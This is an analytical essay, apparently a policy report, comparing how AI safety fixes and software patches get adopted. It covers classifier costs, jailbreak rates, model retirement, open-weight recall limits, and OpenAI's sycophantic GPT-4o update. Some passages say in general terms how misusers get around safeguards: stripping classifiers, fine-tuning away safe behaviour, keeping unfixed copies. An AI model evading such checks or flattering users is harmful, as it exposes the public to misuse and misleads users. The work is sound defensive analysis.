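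An earlier result is a reason for caution. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic's automated researchers found a training method that worked very well on small open-weight models, but it gave no gain when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models.

A provider has to repeat its tests on every version it still offers. The owner of a fine-tuned copy has to test it too, since the extra training may have changed how it responds to the fix. Outsiders can run these tests on open-weight models, as Chen and colleagues did on models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and others.

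### Listing every place the model runs

Providers have an advantage over Equifax here. Every request to a hosted model passes through servers that can record which account sent it and which version answered, so the provider can build much of the inventory from its logs. The logs do not show what the customer's product does with the answer. A customer may have the name of an old version in scripts, scheduled tasks and settings that nobody has opened for a year, or may have bought a product without knowing which model it uses.

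The list also needs to include how people access each model, because the safeguards can differ. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT on 23 April 2026 and in the API a day later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) notes that the company then updated its safety documentation to describe the additional safeguards.

Internal copies of a model are easy to overlook because they are not products. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares AI companies and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. It recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before, rather than after, giving a model to many employees.

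Nobody can compile a complete list of the machines running an open-weight model. Download counts are a poor substitute because a company may download a model once and install it on a thousand machines, or download it a thousand times for an automated test.

### What a safeguard costs

Patches can cause regressions, and a safeguard can make a model slower, more expensive or less helpful. Anthropic has published unusually specific figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains the classifiers on examples generated from written rules about what the model may discuss. The rules allow chemistry homework, for example.

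An early prototype refused too many requests and used too much computing power, as described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The company reduced both costs, then reduced them again in a later version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives these figures, from which the last two rows of the table follow:

| | Version of 2025 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
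| Added computation | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra processors for a service that needs 1,000 | 237 | About 10 |
| Wrong refusals per million harmless requests | 3,800 | 500 |

In Anthropic's tests, the 2025 version cut the success rate of *jailbreaks*, attempts to trick a model past its safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. But it also increased computation by 23.7%, which is a lot for a company that handles millions of conversations. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), presented this version as practical to deploy. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, said that the 2025 version's costs had limited its viability.

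Most of the later saving in compute comes from checking conversations in two stages. The first check runs on every conversation but uses very little compute, because it reuses calculations the model has already made. It passes only suspicious conversations to a classifier that uses more compute. The first check can be oversensitive because it does not refuse anything itself.

The 0.38% refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic calls this a deployment, but Cunningham and colleagues call it a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system judges real conversations without blocking any. If so, the 0.05% is the share of conversations that the system would have refused. Some of the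 flagged conversations may also have been dangerous, in which case the rate of wrong refusals was below 0.05%.

The evidence that the later version protects better is weaker than the evidence that it costs less. People paid to attack it found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 on an earlier system. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Luck could therefore explain the difference, and the researchers had also changed some of the test questions. Still, even if the later version protects only as well as the earlier one, it would be well worth installing at a twentieth of the cost.

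An average refusal rate can also hide a problem that mostly affects a few people. A toxicologist may be wrongly refused far more often than one time in 2,000. The provider might not notice this among millions of conversations about everyday topics, so customers in such fields have to run their own tests.

Further training can have less obvious side effects. In Chen and colleagues' study, the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, in five of them by between 9.5 and 12 percentage points. Anthropic nonetheless says that the study's agents fixed all ten faults without degrading the models' capabilities. Chen and colleagues accepted these fixes because they tested each model on only 200 prompts, too few to reliably detect a fall smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

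Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse in instruction-following but not a smaller change. But all ten scores fell, which is stronger evidence of a change than any single result. If the fixes had no effect on following instructions, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and the chance of ten falls would be roughly one in 1,000. The true chance is somewhat higher because some of the fixes started from the same model, so the results are not fully independent. A company would probably want to test one of these fixes on several thousand prompts before installing it in a customer-service assistant.

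### Rolling out a change and taking it back

OpenAI's withdrawal of its April 2025 update shows how fast a provider can change a hosted model. OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

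Users had the faulty version of GPT-4o for about five days at most, and a partial fix came after three or four. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. After Heartbleed, by contrast, thousands of operators had to install the fix, and some servers were still vulnerable two months later.

This was an easy case, though, because OpenAI could go back to the previous version, whose behavior it already knew, without developing and testing anything new. Going back also meant giving up whatever the update had improved. A hazard that exists in every earlier version would take longer to fix, because there would be no safe version to restore.

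OpenAI might have limited the exposure to about 5 million people a week, instead of 500 million, by holding the update at 1% of users until Sunday. But the A/B test was already a small first stage, and the update passed it, so a staged rollout helps only if someone measures the right thing at each stage.

Customers who pin a version do not get updates until they ask for them, which protects them from a bad update of this kind but also delays good ones. To install a fix that changes the model, they have to switch to the new version and check that their own product still works. The owner of a fine-tuned copy usually has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model.

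### Retiring old versions

A provider can retire a hosted model by switching it off, but users may object. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it after some paying subscribers complained. According to OpenAI (2026), they said they needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

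OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. TechDigest reported that only 0.1% of daily users still used the model when OpenAI announced the date, but that is still 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users.

OpenAI was replacing an older product in August 2025, and people might accept a withdrawal more readily if they knew it was for safety. But they might not, because users enjoy some of the things that make a chatbot hazardous. The people who tried the sycophantic update, for example, had liked it.

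Removal from ChatGPT usually leaves a model available to companies that use the API:

| Model | Leaves ChatGPT | In the API at that point |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 February 2026 | Still available |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 March 2026 | Still available |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 June 2026 | Already withdrawn |
| o3 | 26 August 2026 | Still available |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 October 2026 (planned) | Due to stay available |

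OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT less than six months after releasing it. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that the change also applies to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but only for people who sign in with a subscription. People who connect with an API key can keep using GPT-5.5. Two programmers at the same company could therefore use Codex with different models, and a survey of the company's tools would not show the difference.

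Companies have good reasons to stay with an old model. They may have spent weeks adjusting their instructions to it, and a new model can break a working product, much as a patch can break hospital software. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes how organisations can turn some older models back on in ChatGPT for a limited period.

An old AI model is a danger when its developer puts a safety fix only into newer models. Customers still using the old model then face a known hazard with no patch to install, like an NHS trust running Windows XP. Age alone does not make a model dangerous, and Business Today describes the GPT-5.5 change as part of OpenAI's normal updating of its models.

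Providers can protect an old model by putting the safeguard around it. A classifier can often protect more than one model. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse that it had used for Claude Opus 5. Providers can also encourage customers to use an API name that always points to the latest model. According to Quartz (2026), the API name for GPT-5.5 Instant, a lighter version of GPT-5.5, is "chat-latest", so programs using that name will probably get each successor automatically.

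As a last resort, the provider can set a date after which the old version stops working for everybody. The trade publication Forkast gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for o3 in the API, 107 days after the model left ChatGPT. A provider can check whether old versions are still in use by counting the requests they answer. It should also send test requests by every route that customers use, because a model can be up to date while one of its routes lacks the new classifier.

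### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

The parameters of an open-weight model are ordinary computer files. People who download them can copy, change and share the model, and their copies work without any connection to the publisher, even if the publisher deletes the download. "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back," said Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute after the GPT-4o withdrawal.

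The Apache Software Foundation could not recall old copies of Struts either, but most operators had a reason to replace them because the flaw put their own data at risk. Someone who runs an open-weight model has the same reason to install a fix if, for example, the model tends to reveal customers' personal information. But when a fix targets deliberate misuse, the person it is meant to stop can keep the old copy.

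A provider can enforce a safeguard outside the model, such as a classifier, when it hosts the model, because every request passes through its servers. People who run the model themselves can leave the classifier out. Fine-tuning can also weaken safe behaviour that the developer trained into the model, sometimes unintentionally. Protection against this is one of the indicators the Future of Life Institute uses to judge companies.

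A publisher that discovers a hazard can still do several useful things:

- publish a corrected model, with a notice that describes the hazard and the test results
- make the corrected model the default download, and ask other sites and cloud companies to do the same
- publish the training data and method behind the fix, so that owners of fine-tuned copies can apply it to them
- offer a classifier that operators can run alongside the model

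Cloud companies matter most here, because a single company may run the model for thousands of customers. After Heartbleed, a few hosting companies nearly halved the vulnerable share of the internet's encrypted servers in a day.

Other people can also repair an open-weight model without waiting for its publisher. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a free tool that automatically fine-tunes a model to reduce a given safety failure, and Anthropic has released the software behind Chen and colleagues' study. Each agent in that study cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost up to $960, plus the processors used for training. A small company could afford that, though it would still have to check for side effects such as the fall in instruction-following.

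These measures help people who want a safer model. The publisher's best opportunity to address hazards that depend on misuse is before it releases the parameters. It can first offer the model as a hosted service for a few months, while it can still withdraw it effectively, and then decide whether to publish the parameters.

### How evenly companies have adopted safeguards

The Future of Life Institute's index is the newest independent comparison of AI companies' safety practices. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators and graded nine companies from A to F. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for three of the six categories. Risk assessment covers testing for dangerous abilities, including by outsiders. Current harms covers results on safety tests, safeguards such as protection against harmful fine-tuning, and the company's record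 of incidents. Safety frameworks are companies' published plans for managing serious risks.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D |
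| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Adoption is uneven. The institute advised four of the nine companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) to publish a full safety framework, which the leading companies did some time ago. The gap is not closing quickly. Of the eight companies that also appeared in the previous edition, one improved its overall grade and four got worse grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlights another finding, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, also describes progress on responsible AI as uneven and slower than the spread of AI.

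The grades measure what companies disclose as well as what they do. The institute could not verify most of the companies' claims, and only five of the nine answered its questionnaire, so a company that installed good safeguards but didn't disclose them would get a poor grade. The experts also chose how much weight to give each indicator, so the difference between a C+ and a C means fairly little, but their choices are unlikely to explain the difference between a C+ and an F.

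A grade also does not show how many of a company's models have a particular safeguard, or how long after its invention they got it. Verizon can report that organisations fully fixed 26% of the KEV flaws on their systems, because scanners look for the same flaws on every machine. The index has no comparable figure for AI safety fixes. A good grade does not guarantee that a company applies its precautions everywhere. Several AI companies had misconfigured test environments in 2026, although they already knew how to set them up correctly.

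## Whether AI safety fixes would be adopted as slowly as software patches

Nobody has measured how long a typical AI safety fix takes to reach the systems that need it, so the record of software patches is the nearest substitute. The argument for relying on it has three premises:

1. Useful software fixes often go uninstalled.
2. The causes lie in the institutions that run the software, not in the software itself.
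3. The same causes act on the organisations that build and run AI.

If all three are true, AI safety fixes will often go uninstalled too.

### Famous failures and ordinary ones

People know about Equifax and WannaCry because attackers did great damage through flaws that already had a patch. Such cases can show how an organisation misses a patch, but not how often this happens. Suppose attackers try a known flaw on 100 companies and break into every one that lacks the patch. Whether that is five companies or 60, someone who studies only the companies they broke into will find a missing patch every time.

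Scanner records are better evidence because they include organisations that nobody attacked. In Verizon's data for 2025, organisations completely fixed only 26% of the known exploited vulnerabilities on their systems.

Most missing patches also do no harm, because attackers never use the flaw. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST paper by Mell and Spring (2025), cites research that found evidence of exploitation for only 5% of vulnerabilities. Companies fix about 16% of their vulnerabilities a month. Mell and Spring point out that this would be fine if the 16% included the exploited 5%, but nobody has the data to check.

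A newer figure is lower still. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 vulnerabilities with a first sign of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in those months. The ratio was 2.7% in late 2023. It fell because the number of published CVEs grew much faster than the number exploited. The 1.4% is not quite the share of flaws that attackers use, since many of the 495 dated from earlier years and attackers may yet exploit some of the new ones. (Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells this kind of data.)

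An operator who leaves 95% of patches until the next scheduled upgrade may therefore be managing its systems well, if those patches can safely wait. Prompt patching also cannot stop every attack. Of Garrity's 495 vulnerabilities, 23% showed signs of exploitation on or before the day the CVE was published, though he told Infosecurity Magazine that some of those may already have had a public advisory by then (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*).

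Useful fixes therefore do often go uninstalled, but the evidence for this is the 26% figure, not the huge total of unpatched flaws. There is no equivalent of either number for AI. OpenAI's sycophantic update is well known for the same reason Equifax is, and nobody knows how many unsafe tendencies in models would never have hurt anyone.

### How much of the problem is institutional

The best evidence that institutions affect patching comes from organisations that responded differently to the same patch. TransUnion and Experian dealt with the Struts flaw that Equifax missed, and thousands of GP practices installed the WannaCry patch in a weekend once NHS England required it.

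Software causes part of the delay in patching. Some hospital scanners ran Windows XP, and many devices with Heartbleed had no patch their owners could install. The software also determines how many patches arrive, and even a well-run operator can receive more than its staff can install.

The technical obstacles that delay software patches do not necessarily apply to AI. A provider that can replace a model on its own servers in a day avoids much of what slowed the hospitals, even if it is no better managed.

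### The causes one by one

Businesses that run AI tools on their own servers already have the ordinary patching problem. Garrity found 28 exploited vulnerabilities in AI products in the first half of 2026. Attackers used two flaws in LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, to get in, steal passwords and keys, and install cryptocurrency miners. Neither flaw was on CISA's KEV list when Garrity wrote, so a federal agency running LangFlow might have had a longer deadline to patch them than the danger justified.

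The table rates how strongly each cause of delay would apply to safety fixes to the models themselves, compared with ordinary patching, such as at an NHS trust in 2017. The ratings are judgements, because nobody has measured the differences.

| Cause of delay | Provider of a hosted model | Business using a hosted model | Operator of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided responsibility | Weaker | Stronger | Stronger |
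| Missing inventory | Weaker | About the same | Stronger |
| Local cost, shared benefit | Stronger for costly fixes | About the same | Stronger for fixes against misuse |
| Fear of regression | Weaker | Stronger | About the same |
| No verification | About the same | Stronger | Stronger |
| No authority to compel | About the same | Weaker | Stronger |

**Divided responsibility.** A provider trains the model, tests the fix and installs it, so its chief executive can settle any dispute. A business that uses the model must deal with more parties than Equifax did. If an insurer's claims assistant gives dangerous advice, the provider can change the model and the insurer can change the instructions, but the contractor who built the assistant may be the only one who knows which version of the model it uses. With an open-weight model, the publisher, the person who fine-tuned it, the hosting company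 and the operator may not know of one another.

AI providers have logs of requests to their models, but businesses often have no better list of their AI tools than of their other software. Open-weight models are harder to find than unpatched servers. Durumeric and colleagues could scan for servers with Heartbleed because web servers respond to outside requests, and they could then email the owners. A model on someone's laptop doesn't respond to outside requests, so researchers can't scan for it or email its owner.

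A provider has its own reasons to fix a fault that annoys or harms its customers. When a fix protects strangers, for example by blocking help with weapons, the provider pays for it but most of the benefit goes to other people. A hospital that patches against a worm is in much the same position, as is a business that uses the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model in order to misuse it has no reason to install the fix.

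AI providers can be less cautious than software vendors about a fix that might break something, because they can reverse it more easily. OpenAI returned its users to the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, whereas staff had to repair by hand many of the computers that a CrowdStrike update crashed. A bad fix may still reach hundreds of millions of people. Businesses that build products on a model have more to fear from a change to it than from a software patch, because the change can alter the model's answers in ways that no test of the product covers. Operators of open-weight models have to do their own testing, but they can keep the old model file and switch back to it.

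AI safety fixes are harder for outsiders to verify than software patches. A scanner can often tell from a program's version number whether it has the patch. A business using a hosted model has no similar way to check which classifiers the provider is running. The provider knows, but others mostly have to take its word. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its published reports. Anyone can test a copy of an open-weight model, but the test doesn't show whether other copies have the fix.

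An AI provider can put a classifier around a model without asking its business customers, and it can shut down an old version, whereas NHS Digital could not shut down a trust's computers. Authority over the provider is weaker. CISA can order federal agencies to fix a flaw in three days. According to Anthropic (2026), newer rules in California, New York and the European Union require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, which is much less specific than an order to install a particular fix by a deadline. With an open-weight model, it would be hard even to find the people who should receive such an order.

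On these ratings, a provider's own servers should get most fixes much faster than hospitals got the WannaCry patch, and open-weight models should do worse than hospitals. Businesses are in between, because they get new classifiers automatically but can put off changes to the model itself.

### Competition and Anthropic's pledge to pause

Competition between AI companies could make even the providers slower to adopt safety fixes. It affected the software vendors that were slow to leave memory-unsafe languages, because their engineers could not build new features while rewriting old code. It played little part in the NHS's slow patching, because a hospital that spent a weekend patching did not lose its patients to another.

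An AI company that delays a release to finish a safeguard may lose customers to rivals that don't wait. That loss depends on what the rivals do, whereas patching costs a hospital about the same whether or not other hospitals patch. No company falls behind if they all wait three months, but a company that waits alone bears the whole loss, and the public may gain little because the other companies' models are available without the safeguard.

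Anthropic gave similar reasons when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The original policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if its models reached a new level of capability before it had the safeguards for that level. The new version drops this pledge. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as telling TIME that "it wouldn’t actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models." Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested no company could slow down alone without regulation.

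Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to put some of the safeguards for the higher levels in place alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND says that the strictest standard for protecting a model's parameters from theft cannot currently be met, and that meeting it will probably require help from national security agencies.

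Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund say that a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, but he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy says that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

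Critics doubt that competition is the whole explanation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls it oversimplified but not wrong. Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real but say that Anthropic's own logic should lead it to push harder for regulation. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

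This case offers little direct evidence of how fast companies install safety fixes, because a pause is not a fix. It is more informative that Anthropic still promises its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do, and says it was able to introduce them alone at reasonable cost. It kept a safeguard that slows its service slightly but gave up a promise that could have stopped its main business, which fits the idea that competition mostly threatens expensive fixes. But this is one company's account of its own decision, and it has an obvious reason to describe the safeguards it kept as affordable and the ones it dropped as impossible.

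Competition can also speed up adoption. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies have added classifiers against biological weapons. Anthropic now promises to make a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguard if there is strong evidence that it works better and the cost is comparable. This promise helps only if a competitor adopts the safeguard first, and it doesn't cover expensive fixes.

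### Whether AI hazards can be patched at all

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a reason to think that the patching record is too hopeful a guide to the adoption of AI safety fixes. It was written during the argument over GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI had at first withheld because it might help people produce fake news. Several researchers defended full publication by comparing it to the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, which leads to a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that publication works this way only if an effective defence exists and can spread easily.

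In their view, software usually meets those conditions. Developers can often write a patch in weeks, it removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Many misuses of AI exploit habits instead of code. In 2019, for example, criminals obtained money by imitating a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited the habit of recognising people by voice, which is useful and very old, and which no vendor can remove with an update. A system might detect artificial voices, but someone would have to monitor private calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector.

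They compare this with a weakness in master-key locks. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time.

Shevlane and Dafoe overstate how much faster fixes are delivered for software than for AI. A patch for Struts or Windows did remove the flaw completely, but getting it installed was the hard part. Fixes for a hosted AI model may even reach users faster than software patches do.

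Their stronger point is that some AI hazards have no complete fix. They apply this mainly to deliberate misuse, and say in an appendix that when a technology does harm by accident, people can often repair the technology. OpenAI did this when it withdrew its sycophantic update. Since 2020, providers have also found a partial fix for misuse, at least for hosted models. A classifier can block a criminal's requests, so society does not have to change its habits.

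The argument from patching assumes that someone can test whether a fix works. Anyone can check whether Windows rejects the message that WannaCry used, but it is much harder to check whether a change has made a model less likely to help a skilled person build a biological weapon. Anthropic says that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests no longer support a strong case that the risk is low, but they don't establish that it is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. If a developer cannot tell whether a fix works, the share of systems that have it is a poor measure of their safety.

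### Faster fixes or faster installation

When fixes work, developers must decide whether to concentrate on producing them sooner or on getting them installed. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, presents a simple model of this choice for software. A companion paper of the same name (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) contains the equations.

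The share of computers that attackers can exploit at any time is the chance that an exploit exists multiplied by the chance that a computer still lacks the patch. Lohn and Jackson estimated both from earlier studies. About half of vulnerabilities had an exploit within 50 days, and about half of computers had a typical patch after 100 days. They considered only flaws that became public before a patch existed, roughly a fifth of the total. For these, the exploitable share peaks at 41% on day 55 and falls slowly to 8.5% after a year.

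They then changed the speed of each stage:

| Change | Highest exploitable share | Exploitable share on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers write patches instantly | About 13% lower | About 20% lower |
| Operators install patches five times as fast | About 25% lower | About 75% lower |
| Attackers write exploits instantly | 100% at the start | About 60% higher |
| Attackers and developers both write instantly | 100% at the start | About 30% higher |

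The original gives the benefit of faster installation at day 100 as a decrease of "400 percent", which is impossible. The 75% figure comes from working through the companion paper's equations, in which the share of computers that are exploitable falls from a little over a third to about a tenth.

Faster installation helps far more than faster patch writing because installation is the slow stage. The last row also shows that equal progress in writing patches and exploits would favour attackers, who can use a new exploit immediately while operators still have to test the patch.

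Lohn and Jackson model the discovery of flaws separately. The rate of discovery falls over time as *C* × *t*<sup>−α</sup>, where *C* reflects the initial speed and α how quickly the searcher runs out of ideas. With the values they use, simple automated testing has an α of about 3 and finds around 40 flaws in a program, nearly all in the first few weeks. A large group of people has an α of about 0.4, so they find around 100 in the first year and over 400 in ten years.

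With a faster version of the simple tool, developers could fix the 40 flaws it can find before the program is released. A tool as inventive as people would keep finding flaws long after release, and each would need a patch that operators are slow to install. Lohn and Jackson therefore suggest that inventive AI tools could do more harm than good.

AI systems have since become inventive at finding software vulnerabilities, but there is only modest evidence so far that this has caused harm. Garrity traced 1,061 published vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other vulnerabilities. It is too early to be sure, because attackers often exploit a vulnerability months or years later. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a post on LessWrong, argues that AI discovery will favour defenders in the long run, but that slow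 patching will leave many people exposed in the meantime.

The model's assumption that developers write patches quickly has held up less well, as Project Glasswing's backlog of reported but unpatched flaws shows. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* concludes that the bottlenecks are now checking reports, writing fixes and absorbing patches, rather than finding flaws.

Hosted AI may reverse the model's result. If a provider can install a fix everywhere in a week but needs three months to find the hazard and develop a working fix, installing it five times as fast saves less than six days. For open-weight models, installation is probably still the slow stage, as it was for software in 2022.

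### Average coverage and the worst case

Most models have both hosted and independent users, or have close competitors that anyone can download, so the speed of the best provider is only part of the picture. Suppose that 80% of the use of a model is hosted and the provider fixes 95% of that within 30 days. The other 20% runs on machines that the provider does not control, where the unfixed share halves every 60 days. These figures are invented. On day 30, the unfixed share of all use is

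0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.5<sup>30/60</sup> = 0.04 + 0.141 = 0.181

or about 18%. More than three-quarters of this is in the fifth of use that the provider doesn't control. If the provider fixed its entire hosted service, the total would fall only to 14%. Halving the time that the other operators take would do just as much good. The calculation also assumes that every independent operator installs the fix eventually. If a quarter of that use never gets it, the total can never fall below 5%.

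For a hazard such as sycophancy or poor medical advice, the 18% of use without the fix is the right figure to watch, because the harm is roughly proportional to the number of conversations in that share. Fixing the other 82% prevents about 82% of the harm if the remaining users are no more vulnerable than the rest.

The share of use covered by a fix is a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will look for a model without the safeguard, and may need only one. If the unfixed copies are capable enough and easy to find, covering 82% of use may hardly reduce the danger. Theft of a model's parameters is similar, because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy.

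For these hazards, the number of operators matters as well as their average performance. If each operator independently has a 1% chance of missing the fix, the chance that at least one of *n* operators misses it is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. That is about 5% for five operators and over 99% for 500, though on average 99% of operators have the fix in both cases. To keep the chance at 5% with 500 operators, each operator's chance of missing the fix could be no more than about 1 in 10,000.

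Five operators might be the leading companies that host their own models, and 500 might be a small fraction of those running a popular open-weight model. But operators do not really fail independently. If all 500 rent the model from one cloud company that installs the fix for them, and that company has a 1% chance of missing it, the chance that at least one operator goes without the fix falls from over 99% to 1%. If the cloud company does miss it, however, all 500 go without the fix.
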